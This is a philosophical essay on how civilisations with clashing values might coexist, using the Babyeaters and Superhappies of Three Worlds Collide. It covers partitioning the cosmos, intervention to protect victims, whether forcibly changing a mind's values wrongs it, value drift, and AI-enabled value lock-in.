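Civilisations might agree to live separately if they cannot agree on how to live together. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) ask what humans should request from a genie that can rearrange the whole accessible cosmos but cannot reason morally. They propose keeping Earth and its surroundings for humans and other terrestrial life, and converting everything else into whatever has the most moral value.

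The compromise is attractive because one side wants far less of the universe than the other. The preserve could include the entire Milky Way, with its 100 billion to a trillion stars, and still leave the optimisers all but one of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach. The compromise also limits the damage if an optimiser pursues the wrong goal. If a machine told to maximise happiness fills the cosmos with smiley faces instead, there will still be life on Earth, provided that the machine stays out of the preserve.

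Some people would reject any compromise, because if the optimised world is better, every acre of Earth that humans keep is a small loss. Baum and Owe admit that they cannot definitively refute this. Others would leave the whole cosmos as it is, because they value natural processes even on dead planets. Baum and Owe answer that nobody would want to turn Earth into another dead planet, which suggests that making a dead planet more like Earth would be an improvement.

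They also consider designs with more than two parts. Human factions could each get a slice of the sky. Any other inhabited planets could become preserves too, scattered through the cosmos like the holes in Swiss cheese. In another version, the inhabitants' values would also shape the territory around them. A powerful human civilisation would have to plan for this before it expanded, because the inhabitants might be too weak to insist on it.

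Tomasik likewise thinks factions should divide the universe before anyone sends out the first probes. A parliament for our supercluster of galaxies would need about 110 million years for each round of talks, because even at the speed of light it would take that long for representatives to arrive and decisions to travel back. Even then, nobody could easily check whether the inhabitants of a distant galaxy were keeping their promises.

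Separation works well for people who disagree about what to do with empty space, but it doesn't help those who care about what happens on the other side of the border. No distance would have satisfied the Superhappies, because they wanted children on Earth to stop hurting and did not want Earth's land.

### Rules from a larger community

Both sides of a border might also have neighbours more powerful than either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. If the universe is infinite or immensely large, it very likely contains many advanced civilisations, which could make up the host. The host might also consist of beings simulating our world, or of a god.

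These beings may have norms among themselves, as countries do. Such norms could develop through contact, or because advanced civilisations tend to end up with similar values. Beings who never meet might coordinate by predicting one another's choices. Bostrom thinks humans would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect these norms. A traveller sharing a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open should usually leave it open, even if he is strong enough to close it.

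A good cosmic citizen, in Bostrom's sense, could still use some resources for its own peculiar purposes, but it would not decide how much. The cosmic host might give each civilisation one vote, or give more votes to older or stronger ones. Bostrom thinks humans should not insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to them. He wants any superintelligent AI that humans build to become a good cosmic citizen.

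If Bostrom is right, even the Superhappies have a selfish reason to treat weaker species well, since someone stronger might be judging them. But nobody knows what the norms are. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea depends on poorly grounded assumptions about what aliens and advanced AIs want and whether their thinking converges. The norms might also be terrible. A host of mostly Babyeaters could have norms against mercy to children, and humans would then have a prudential reason to comply but little moral reason.

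### When the neighbours have victims

The paperclip sect is easy to tolerate because it hurts nobody. Carlsmith would not tolerate a parent who tortures a child in private, or a state that commits genocide within its own borders. Outsiders who intervene cross a boundary, but often to stop someone else from crossing a more important one. On this view, the norm that protects the sect also protects the Babyeater children, because they have boundaries too. But Carlsmith thinks that if Fridman woke up among peaceful paperclip-makers who never suffered, he should mostly leave them alone.

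Mutual advantage doesn't protect the Babyeaters' children, because they have nothing to trade and no fallback. Humans and adult Babyeaters could sign a treaty that benefits both, exchanging physics for art, while the adults go on eating the children. Ord acknowledges that a moral trade can make things worse in the eyes of people outside it, and here the children are outside it. The case for rescuing them therefore has to come from concern for the children themselves.

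That case is very strong. The Babyeaters eat ten times their adult population every year, so a war that killed every adult would kill fewer than they eat in six weeks. War is therefore not always worse than what it prevents. But counting lives is not enough, because by that measure alone, exterminating the Babyeaters would be acceptable even when a gentler rescue would work.

There are several serious arguments against intervening:

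- The rescuers may be mistaken. The human crew had studied the aliens' records for only a day before they began talking about raising an army.
- Lasting reform may have to come from within a society. This is often a good reason for patience, but it assumes that the victims live long enough to take part. Of every hundred Babyeater children, one survives, and it grows up to eat others.
- Winning a war is only the start. Somebody would have to raise billions of alien children and govern their parents. Bostrom warns that clumsy meddling by third parties can do harm and draw them into the conflict.
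- Almost any conqueror can find victims to rescue. The Superhappies found them on Earth.

The last is the most worrying, because a rule that lets the strong decide when to intervene will serve their interests. The rule can be narrowed. Rescuers should use force only against severe harm to individuals who do not accept it, and only when the evidence is good, gentler methods have failed, and there is a realistic chance of success. They should stop once the victims are safe.

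The Babyeaters' practice easily meets the conditions about harm and consent. Whether humans could win the war and manage the peace is much less certain. They should first try to trade, though Tomasik points out that people tend to become more stubborn when offered money to give up a sacred value, and are more willing to give it up for another sacred value. Ord also warns that paying people to stop doing something can encourage them to start, so a Babyeater rewarded for each child it spared might spawn more children.

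Human children in terrible pain also suffer a severe harm that they do not accept. But most human parents would gladly take a better painkiller, so the Superhappies could have offered one. At most, the rule would let them overrule the few parents who refused one while their child was in agony. The novella leaves its readers to supply this sort of principle, which permits rescuing the Babyeater children without permitting the Superhappies to remake humanity.

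### Agents that may feel nothing

All of this assumes that the other side is conscious. Some alien or artificial agents might have plans and preferences but no experiences, and it is unclear whether anyone would owe them tolerance.

Carlsmith is unusually open to the idea that people would owe moral consideration to agents that are not conscious. He doubts that present concepts of consciousness are clear enough to carry so much moral weight. He imagines aliens who examine human brains and conclude that humans are not "schmonscious", because human introspection lacks some feature they consider essential. Humans would not want to lose their rights on those grounds, so Carlsmith prefers to err on the side of inclusion. To exclude things like thermostats, he tentatively suggests considering how sophisticated an agent's thinking is and whether it would have made a good partner for cooperation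 in other circumstances.

Humans seem to have reason to make agreements with an agent that feels nothing, and to honour them, because it can still keep a promise, respect a border or start a war. But if it is certain that the agent feels nothing, humans have no reason to sympathise with it. Breaking its paperclips hurts nobody, and its wishes should give way when a conscious being badly needs the same resources.

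Such an agent could therefore be a partner without being able to suffer, which matters for deciding when to intervene. If the young that the Babyeaters ate had no experiences, as in the life cycle that the Superhappies designed for them, outsiders would have no suffering to stop and much less reason to intervene. But outsiders would first have to be very sure that the young had no experiences, and their evidence would be the young's screams and simple objections.

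## Whether changing a mind's values wrongs it

Outsiders who are sure that the young suffer still have to decide what they may do to the adults. An adult Babyeater would fight having its mind rewritten but approve of the change afterwards. Similarly, in the "Normal Ending" of *Three Worlds Collide*, Akon dreads the bargain but will be happy once it has changed him. Whether such a change wrongs a mind seems to depend on whether it should be judged by the mind's earlier values, its later ones, or some weighting of both.

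### How much weight each side gets

Suppose a person's life after a change is worth −10 by their old values and +20 by their new ones, and their life without the change is worth 0 by both. The table multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

| How to set the weights | Old values | New values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old values count | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| The old values count for more | 0.7 | 0.3 | −1 |
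| Both count equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | +5 |
| Each counts by years held (40 before, 160 after) | 0.2 | 0.8 | +14 |
| Only the new values count | 0 | 1 | +20 |

The change counts as an improvement whenever the new values get more than a third of the weight. Everyone in the table agrees on the facts and both scores, so whether the change is an improvement depends only on the choice of weights.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends weighing both present and future values. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are that person's past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer, a life she rates at 2, and becoming a conservation officer, which she rates at 6. She knows that police work would make her value conformity more, and that she would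 then rate being a police officer at 18. On Pettigrew's view, she should join the police if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight.

Pettigrew argues that reason permits almost any weights, but he suggests what people might consider in setting them. They might give weight to a self that made sacrifices from which the present self benefits, that shares the present self's memories and beliefs, or that has similar values. For example, a musician who has just lost all interest in music might still owe something to her past self, whose years of practice and study won her a university place in physics.

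Pettigrew proposes giving a future self less weight the further its values are from present ones. This stops modifiers from justifying almost anything by instilling a strong enough craving for it. With a fixed weight of 0.3, they could raise the result from −1 to +53 by raising the new approval from +20 to +200. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes someone who says he will make your life go better, then injects you with an addictive drug and supplies it for life. The drug gives you no pleasure, but every morning you have an intense desire for it that you can satisfy at once. Few people would call this a benefit. Under Pettigrew's proposal, more extreme approval counts for less because it is further from present values. But when the new values are radically alien, this comes close to letting the old values decide.

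The scores also need a common scale. Utility has no single correct scale, just as temperature can be measured equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we doubled the new self's scores, so that +20 became +40, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give +5 instead of −1. We can probably compare how much Aneri wants something at age 20 and at age 40, but we may not be able to compare a human's horror with the contentment of something that thinks like a Superhappy.

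Even with a common scale, Pettigrew's method is meant for people choosing for their own selves. The Superhappies are not one of Akon's selves, so the method doesn't entitle them to set his weights. Akon can use an average to decide whether to accept a change, but it doesn't determine whether someone else may impose that change on him.

### Letting the earlier values decide

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would replace all his desires and raise his lifetime wellbeing. In St. Jules's version, from *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, Arneson loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. After taking the pill, he would leave them all and spend his days happily reading about science, and he would be better off by every general measure of life satisfaction. St. Jules thinks the pill would still be worse for Arneson if he would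 rather honour his attachments.

The argument relies on a difference between the two verdicts. Forcing the pill on Arneson treats an existing person in a way he rejects at the time. If he is left alone, the happy reader never exists, so nobody has a complaint. St. Jules does not conclude that people are always right about their own good. A teenager who ignores the wishes he will have at 60 neglects someone who will exist anyway, whereas Arneson neglects only wishes that the pill would create.

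A weaker view would allow the change if the gain exceeded some threshold. St. Jules rejects this as still imposing too much on other people, but the view does not imply that a trivial attachment outweighs any gain, however large.

People can also care about things without assuming that they always will. Parfit observes that we want some things only if we will still want them when the time comes. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. But from the age of 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to be one. Akon's attachment to human life seems to be unconditional in the same way. Telling him that he will stop caring does not answer his objection, because that is part of what he objects to.

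Parfit thinks that people can usually ignore a past desire if it rested on an ideal they now reject. He also considers the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and spontaneity but knows that in twenty years he will value security and status. Treating both sets of values equally would mean giving as much weight to what he finds contemptible as to what he believes in. Parfit calls this irrational and concludes that people must give priority to the ideals they hold now.

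This supports Akon's refusal to be changed, but after the change it would equally support his refusal to be changed back, so an outsider can't use it to decide which Akon is right. It does show that a person can resist a change of ideals without making a mistake, even if they know they would later welcome it.

### Letting the later values decide

The fact that people will be glad of a change doesn't show that it is good for them, because they might have been just as glad of the alternative. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a laboratory canteen offers two menus, each with a pill that changes your tastes. The first pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and you are then served the sorbet. The second makes you hate sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream only slightly less, and you are served the ice cream. You will wish you had got the other dessert with the first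 menu and be glad you didn't with the second, yet the first menu is plainly better because you get a dessert you love instead of one you hate.

The philosopher Krister Bykvist explains why in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007). He considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. One set of his numbers fits this case, with positive scores for a life the person favours and negative scores for one they dislike.

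| | View of married life | View of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If they marry | −2 | 0 |
| If they stay single | 8 | 6 |

In both rows the person would prefer the other life, so that preference doesn't show which life is better. Bykvist compares what each possible self thinks of the life it actually leads and treats its opinion of the other life as irrelevant. The married self rates its own life −2 and the single self rates its own 6, so staying single is better for the person.

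Applied to Akon, this compares only how much the altered Akon would like his life with how much the unaltered Akon would like his. It doesn't count either Akon's present horror at the Superhappies' life or his future distaste for ours. The comparison would probably favor the Superhappies.

But Bykvist's model does not cover Akon's case. Bykvist assumes that each possible self keeps the same attitudes for life, and sets aside conflicts between earlier and later attitudes, so the model is better suited to choosing between two upbringings than to changing a grown man's values. Bykvist also assumes that the preferences are rational and autonomous and that the lives are equally worth wanting, but both assumptions are in dispute when someone has installed the preferences. Finally, the model measures how well a life goes, which does not settle whether the person was wronged. A thief who invests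 your savings without asking and doubles them has left you better off but has still wronged you.

### Why approval can be worthless

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting their wants to what they can get. He distinguished this unconscious adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, as a Stoic might. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described severely malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them to see their situation differently, so their earlier lack of complaint was not evidence that they were well off.

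Engineered approval is even weaker evidence. The women in Andhra Pradesh might have complained if things had got bad enough. But if a procedure makes people approve of whatever it does to them, they are as likely to approve of a terrible change as a good one. A machine that could make Akon grateful for a painless life could also make him grateful for a life of heaping stones, so his gratitude would be evidence only that the machine worked.

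Some changes leave a person's judgement alone. Suppose a patient refuses a painkiller, gets it by mistake and is relieved. She has learned something, and her approval is good evidence, because the drug removed her pain without changing her opinion of pain and she could still have disapproved. The altered Akon's happiness would also be real, and a good thing in his life, even if it didn't show whether the Superhappies had any right to change him.

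Being able to change people back would help. St. Jules imagines a second pill that restores Arneson's old attachments while he still remembers the other life. He might then judge the first pill a mistake, or ask for it again. But the happy reader he becomes after the first pill may refuse the second, so Arneson would have to arrange the restoration in advance.

Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman suggests that such an arrangement could be binding. In Pettigrew's retelling, a young socialist count, Pyotr, signs a document giving his future estates to the peasants. Only his wife Anna can cancel it, and she promises not to, even if he later asks her to. When he grows conservative and does ask, Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man is in an important sense not the person she made the promise to. If Parfit is right, Arneson's friends could rightly hold him to the second pill.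 Even then, his verdict would not be perfectly neutral, because he would look back on the other life with his old values.

### Why refusal can mislead

People often prefer what they have merely because they have it. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had been given. In a survey of Californian electricity customers, 60.2% of those with reliable service preferred to keep it at its existing price, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

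*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) uses these findings to question opposition to making people more intelligent. Bostrom and Ord ask anyone who thinks increasing a trait would be bad whether decreasing it would be good. Someone who thinks both would be bad must explain why the trait is already at or near its best level. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of intelligence.

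They also propose a double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and doctors offset it with a treatment that permanently makes people cleverer. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence begins to rise. If nobody would add new poison to stop the rise, people have a strong reason to want the treatment today, even without the poison.

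The same argument can be made about heartbreak. Imagine that a virus doubles its pain, and doctors restore the usual level by permanently halving people's sensitivity to it. When the virus dies out, heartbreak will hurt half as much as it does today. Anyone who would not then want full sensitivity restored should doubt their objection to halving the pain today.

The test does not always favour change. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might not be worth the cost of new clothes and buildings, and that the test is less informative about very large changes. Abolishing pain altogether is a much larger change than halving heartbreak, and the clause about eating infants does not raise or lower a trait.

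A deeper limit of the test is that it is much less useful for judging basic values. It can expose bias about how much pain or intelligence people should have because it relies on aims that stay fixed, but here the aims themselves are being adjusted. Someone who thinks honesty and kindness matter equally will expect worse decisions from a person who cares more about honesty, and also from one who cares more about kindness. They would fail the test in both directions, but their own values are enough to explain why.

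Refusals can also come from ignorance. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned any other way and changes what they care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses durian, a pungent fruit, as an example of the first part. Hearing that durian smells like dead rats does not tell you what eating the fruit is like, or whether you will love it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives parenthood as Paul's main example of an experience that does both. On this view, Akon cannot know what he is turning down.

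One reply is that people can estimate how much they would value an experience without knowing what it is like. A couple can ask parents and notice which of their friends seem happier. This works less well for Akon, because only people the bargain has already changed could tell him about life after it, and their approval may be engineered.

His ignorance would weaken his acceptance as much as it weakens his refusal. It also doesn't give better-informed people the right to decide for him. A man who has refused to have children might have loved being a father, but that doesn't entitle anyone to force a child on him.

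### Making a new mind instead

A mind that does not exist yet cannot refuse the values its makers choose for it. Suppose engineers can build either a mind that loves human music or one that loves heaping stones. If they build the one that loves heaping stones, they take nothing from it and override no earlier values.

Even if the heap-builder's life is worse, it may be hard to say whom they could have wronged. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus, and any child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about 40. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. Most people think she should wait. But waiting would produce a different child, from a different egg and sperm, so the child she conceives now could not have had a healthier life. If that life is worth living, she has not made the child worse off. This is the non-identity problem, which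 Parfit made famous.

It seems much more plausible that an act can be wrong without being worse for anyone than that Deborah does nothing wrong by refusing to wait. So the makers of a new mind can't justify giving it any values they like just by showing that no one is worse off. Suppose they built a servant who loved being a servant. It would approve of its life only because they had designed it to, so its approval would be as weak a defence as the altered Akon's. They would have to show that its life was good for other reasons and that it would not harm anyone else.

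Some cases fall in between. If a doctor alters an embryo's genes so that the child grows up more cheerful, as Pearce proposes, it is probably still the same child. So someone exists who could have had a different character, although they never held the values the doctor prevented. The Babyeater young are similar if rescuers alter them before they want to eat children. Bykvist's comparison of alternative lives fits these cases better than it fits Akon's.

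A change can also be so thorough that it effectively creates a new mind. Bostrom and Ord concede that a radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person who existed before. But they note that children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. St. Jules treats killing people and replacing them with happier ones as an extreme form of altering their attitudes. If Akon did not survive the bargain, the man who approved of it afterward would be someone else and could not consent on Akon's behalf.

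### Persuasion, drugs and force

The three answers disagree most about force.

| | Earlier values decide | Later values decide | Both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest persuasion | Acceptable, since people judge the reasons by standards they already have | Acceptable if they end up glad | Usually acceptable |
| Educating a child | Few settled values to respect | Depends on what the adult will think | Mostly depends on what the adult will think |
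| A drug taken by choice | Acceptable | A mistake if they regret it | Depends on the weights they choose |
| Forced rewriting | Wrong | Acceptable if they end up content | Acceptable if the new approval is strong enough |

A good argument and successful brainwashing may both leave people glad their values changed, so we can't use the third column to tell them apart. This seems to me a decisive objection to judging a change by later values alone.

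A school that taught girls to want very little would also pass, because they would grow up content. Education therefore needs a further test, such as whether pupils learn about other ways of living and can later reject what their teachers taught them.

Consent removes most of the conflict for adults. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail, who has the balance right, will gradually change him. He approves of the change by his present values, so nobody wrongs him by encouraging it, and a safe drug with the same effect would not obviously be worse. But consenting to one small change does not mean consenting to the eventual result, because each change may alter the values he uses to judge the next. Anyone offering Giang a long course of treatment should ask him about the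 likely result before starting.

Forced change is easiest to defend when it restores a person's own values. If a brain tumour makes a gentle man cruel, surgeons who remove it against his protests are acting on the values he held for most of his life. Otherwise, no one should normally change an adult's values against a clear and settled refusal, even if the adult would be grateful later.

People who harm others are different, because their victims' interests also count. Locking up a violent man overrides his wishes, and may be justified even if he never agrees. Changing his values might also be justified, but restraint is usually better because a prisoner keeps his values and can still argue that his jailers are mistaken. If his values were successfully changed, he would no longer object, so the people who changed them might never find out if they were wrong.

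The rescuers could offer a captured Babyeater a choice between confinement and losing the desire to eat children. This would pressure him, but it would differ from a robber's offer because the rescuers would be entitled to confine him anyway. If there were far too many adults to confine, and trade and persuasion had failed, the rescuers might have to change some of them by force. They should then remove only the desire that endangers the children, and leave as much as possible of the honour and friendship that developed around it. The Superhappies could not use this defence to justify abolishing Akon's capacity for heartbreak, because it does not threaten anyone else's children.

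## Whether values can or should be held still

Even a people that defeated every attempt to change its values would have to pass them on to its children, who never adopt all of them. The result is value drift, the gradual change of values across time or generations that nobody chose as a whole. Protecting human values from aliens or artificial successors is worth much less if those values would have faded anyway. The alternative to drift is lock-in, in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can change it. Lock-in would end the drift but also make today's mistakes permanent.

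### Descendants nobody would have voted for

The economist Robin Hanson (2023), in *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, argues that people who worry about AIs with the wrong values are mostly worried about change. He assumes that human cultures are very plastic and have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at a rate that roughly follows technological and economic change. He also assumes that this change will probably become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon hold very different values even if nobody builds an advanced AI, and some people alive today may live to see those descendants take over.

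Hanson thinks that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. A devout medieval farmer might have admired our medicine but been appalled that many of his descendants never pray. Hanson thinks progress happened partly because nobody saw the future clearly enough to stop it. About fifty years ago, the public thought it could see a nuclear-powered future unusually clearly, and in effect voted against it.

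But even if values changed at random, each generation would see history as progress towards its own values, because it would judge the past by them. Our approval of past changes is therefore weak evidence that drift tends to improve values, and our ancestors' disapproval would be equally weak evidence that it tends to make them worse. There is stronger evidence that some changes were improvements. Slaves presumably wanted to be free long before their masters' descendants agreed that they should be, so abolition served an interest that already existed.

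Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* reconstructs Hanson's criticism of people who fear future AIs more than future humans. They do so because they think AIs are more likely to murder everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and to have values that would leave the future worth almost nothing. Hanson denies both claims. He reports that most people who answered him assume future humans would share far more of our values than AIs would, but can't explain why.

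As long as our descendants have human bodies and brains and need to be brought up, they will probably care about food, company and their children. Genetic engineering or digital minds could remove that common ground, so we have more reason to trust the next few centuries than the distant future. Hanson's argument can also lead to the opposite of his conclusion, because someone convinced that their descendants will be as alien as an AI may decide to fear both.

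### How quickly a value fades

Small losses in the weight people give a value compound over generations. Suppose each generation gives a value 95% of the weight its parents gave it. After n generations, the value keeps 0.95ⁿ of its original weight, which is 36% after 20 generations and 0.6% after 100. The table assumes 25 years per generation.

| Share passed on each time | After 20 generations (500 years) | After 100 (2,500 years) | After 1,000 (25,000 years) |
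|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Practically nothing |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

A parent would hardly notice a 5% loss, but a value keeps even half its weight after 100 generations only if each generation passes on 99.3% of it. If Hanson is right that change will become fifty times faster, the losses in the first column would take ten years instead of 500.

The model omits most of what makes real values last. People can revive old ideals from books. Biology may also keep some values from fading below a certain level. If human nature accounted for 60% of the weight that parents give to their children's welfare, and the remaining 40% faded at 5% per generation, then 74% of the original weight would remain after 20 generations, and it would never fall below 60%. Real change also doesn't happen at a steady rate, since a conquest or a new religion can transform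 a society within one lifetime.

The model also omits what replaces the lost value. Europeans care much less about noble birth than they did 500 years ago, and few wish they still cared as much.

### What competition favours

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that competition could remove what people value even if each step made sense to whoever took it. He imagines people who run as software and can copy themselves. In one scenario, they hand more and more of their mental work to specialised programs, because doing so makes them more productive, until nothing conscious remains. In another, they stay conscious but gradually lose humour, play, music and love. Evolution may have favoured these traits partly because they are hard to fake and so helped people impress mates and allies. If an audit could prove someone's abilities more easily, people who still spent time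 on play or music would lose out to those who spent that time working.

No single group can prevent this by keeping its own hobbies, because it would lose ground to groups that gave theirs up. Bostrom therefore thinks that stopping the trend would take a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top. This might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody enforced.

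Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the rise of agriculture as a historical case. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food per acre and so supported more people. When the two fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Probably few of them would have chosen this, and nobody could choose or prevent it for humanity as a whole.

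Early farmers may have wanted much the same things as their foraging ancestors but gotten less of them. So people could lose control of the future even if they passed on their values perfectly.

Assadi considers three possible safeguards against such a future: a world government that banned advantageous but unwanted practices, strong cooperation among the main powers, or weapons and defences that made territory easy to hold, so that communities could ignore their rivals. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no world government forms, a 70% chance that strong cooperation is also missing in that case, and a 50% chance that defenders then have no great advantage. The chance that all three safeguards are missing is then about 25%. These figures are only illustrative, but to dismiss the danger, someone would have to be very confident in at least one safeguard.

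Countries can ignore some competitive pressures today. For example, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although this probably costs them money. Assadi suspects this freedom may be temporary. People have wealth to spare because economies have grown faster than populations. Technology has also changed too quickly for competition to settle on whatever works best at each stage.

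Hanson has since come to worry about too little competition. The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive* introduces an interview about his warning that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made civilisations robust. In the past, he argues, many small societies tried different customs, and war, famine and disease weeded out those that worked badly. Today a few large, rich and increasingly similar cultures change their norms quickly, and almost none of them fail, so bad changes can accumulate. His main example is the fall in birth rates below replacement, which he thinks could eventually leave the world to small, insular groups that still have many children.

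"Maladaptive" in this argument means bad at surviving and spreading, not morally bad. Customs can be very well adapted without being good, as the Babyeaters' were. But a culture that dies out cannot carry on its values, however good they are. Hanson's worry and Bostrom's are compatible, since cultures may drift freely while life is easy and then face harsh selection when it gets hard, and present values could be lost through either process.

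### Why people expect their values to last

People also seem to underestimate how much their values will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through a television show's website and asked them to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared each age group's forecasts with the memories of people ten years older (18-year-olds with 28-year-olds, for example). The forecasters expected less change than the older people remembered. The gap shrank with age but remained among people over 50.

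In another experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years' time. Others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier play that week. Some of the difference may be due to how bands change over ten years.

One objection is that people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Jarrett (2013), in *“The End of History Illusion” Illusion*, says the effect would be easier to believe with data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues had such data for personality, from another study that tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two tests was 0.52, on a scale where higher numbers mean less change. Agreement between current and remembered personality was 0.51, and between current and predicted personality 0.65. So people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little.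 However, the two studies used different questionnaires, and there was no such check for values.

People also expect public opinion to move toward their own views. In *Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers et al. (2017) asked 254 Americans about nine subjects, from abortion to soft drinks. Depending on the subject, between 64% and 91% predicted that opinion would move their way. Of those who wanted abortion to be easier to get, 91% expected more Americans to want this in twenty years, compared with 47% of those who wanted it to be harder. A further survey found a similar effect in China, Japan and the United Kingdom, but no statistically significant one in the Netherlands.

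The belief was stronger when people saw their opinion as objective. Some participants wrote about why a sensible person might share their preference for Apple or Android phones, and 85% of them expected their preferred system to be more popular in five years. Among those who wrote about why a sensible person might prefer the other system, 70% expected their own to be more popular. If the same is true of morals, the people most certain that their values are correct will worry least about losing them.

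People who expect the future to come round to their values may do less to make sure that it does. In 2014, a Democratic fund-raising group sent emails to 660,542 addresses, telling half that its candidate for governor of Florida was ahead and half that he was behind. The first message brought in 145 donations and the second 196. Both numbers are tiny, and an election campaign is very different from a change in values over centuries.

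These errors also affect how people think about lock-in. Someone who believes their values have reached their final form will see little to lose by freezing them.

### What it would take to freeze values

Until recently, nobody could have frozen a society's values, because rulers died and their heirs reinterpreted their writings. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI able to do what humans can do would remove this obstacle. Such AI could preserve a very detailed description of somebody's values and run institutions that competently pursued them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself.

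Digital copying makes this plausible. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1% chance of getting a particular entry wrong in a century. If its keepers hold three copies and follow the majority, the chance of error is about 0.03%, and with five copies it is about 0.001%. They can then repair the faulty copies and start again. The share passed on, as defined in the table above, would be so close to 100% that the number of generations would hardly matter. Assadi adds that AIs need not age or die, and that their keepers could reset any whose goals had drifted.

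In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, considers why a government might want to prevent further change. Change becomes less attractive as technology gives people more control and leaves less room for improvement, so a government that thought most of the gains had already been made might prefer to keep everything as it was.

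### Lewis's Conditioners

The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis described this danger in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), whose argument Carlsmith examines in one of his essays on control over the future. Lewis claimed that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, and of earlier generations over later ones. He imagined a generation, perhaps in the hundredth century, that could make its descendants whatever it pleased. A few hundred planners, whom he called the Conditioners, would then decide the values of billions. Later people might own wonderful machines, but the Conditioners would already have decided how they would use them.

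Lewis accepted moral teaching when the teacher believes what he teaches. He compared a Roman father who believes it is sweet to die for one's country, and teaches this to his son, to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who only thinks the belief is useful for his son to hold is more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes his birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis thought the Conditioners would all be like the poultry-keeper, because they would no longer recognise any moral standard above their own wishes.

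Carlsmith thinks this would count too many people as tyrants. It would include parents who taught their children to share but didn't believe in an objective morality. Those parents could not avoid the charge by teaching only what the child would endorse, because a small child's values may not yet be definite enough to determine what that is.

He also denies that shaping a person's values makes that person less free. Suppose you can create either Alice, who wants paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, and whichever one you create will get a powerful machine. You create Bob because you know he will use the machine to make joy. Bob can still think as long as he likes and do whatever he decides. He is as free as someone whose character came from blind natural causes.

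This seems right about Bob, but lock-in would go further than creating him. Machines might, for example, watch Bob's descendants and reset anyone who starts to doubt the value of joy. Even if none of them ever doubted it, they would lack Bob's freedom to act on a change of mind. Lewis's fear of "the dead hand of the great planners" fits this case much better than it fits ordinary parents.

The Conditioners could also be wrong. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's guest essay for Forethought, compares lock-in to the ancient Egyptians forcing every later society to share their values. Nearly all past societies accepted some terrible injustice, and it would be very suspicious if ours were the first that didn't. This objection is more persuasive than the charge of tyranny because it should worry even someone who would happily impose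 good values on everybody.

### Letting values change by argument

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that humanity should keep its options open and build what he calls a morally exploratory world, in which better views win out over time. He admits that this is paradoxical, because people may have to lock in a few institutions, such as protections for free speech, to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

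Bentham's Bulldog would go much further and hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values through moral reflection. The essay argues that if values stay the same over very long periods, somebody must have locked them in, which is terrifying. If they drift, the future will seem alien to us whoever runs it, so alien values are not a drawback specific to AI control. Bentham's Bulldog would rather have careful reasoning direct the change than leave it to competition.

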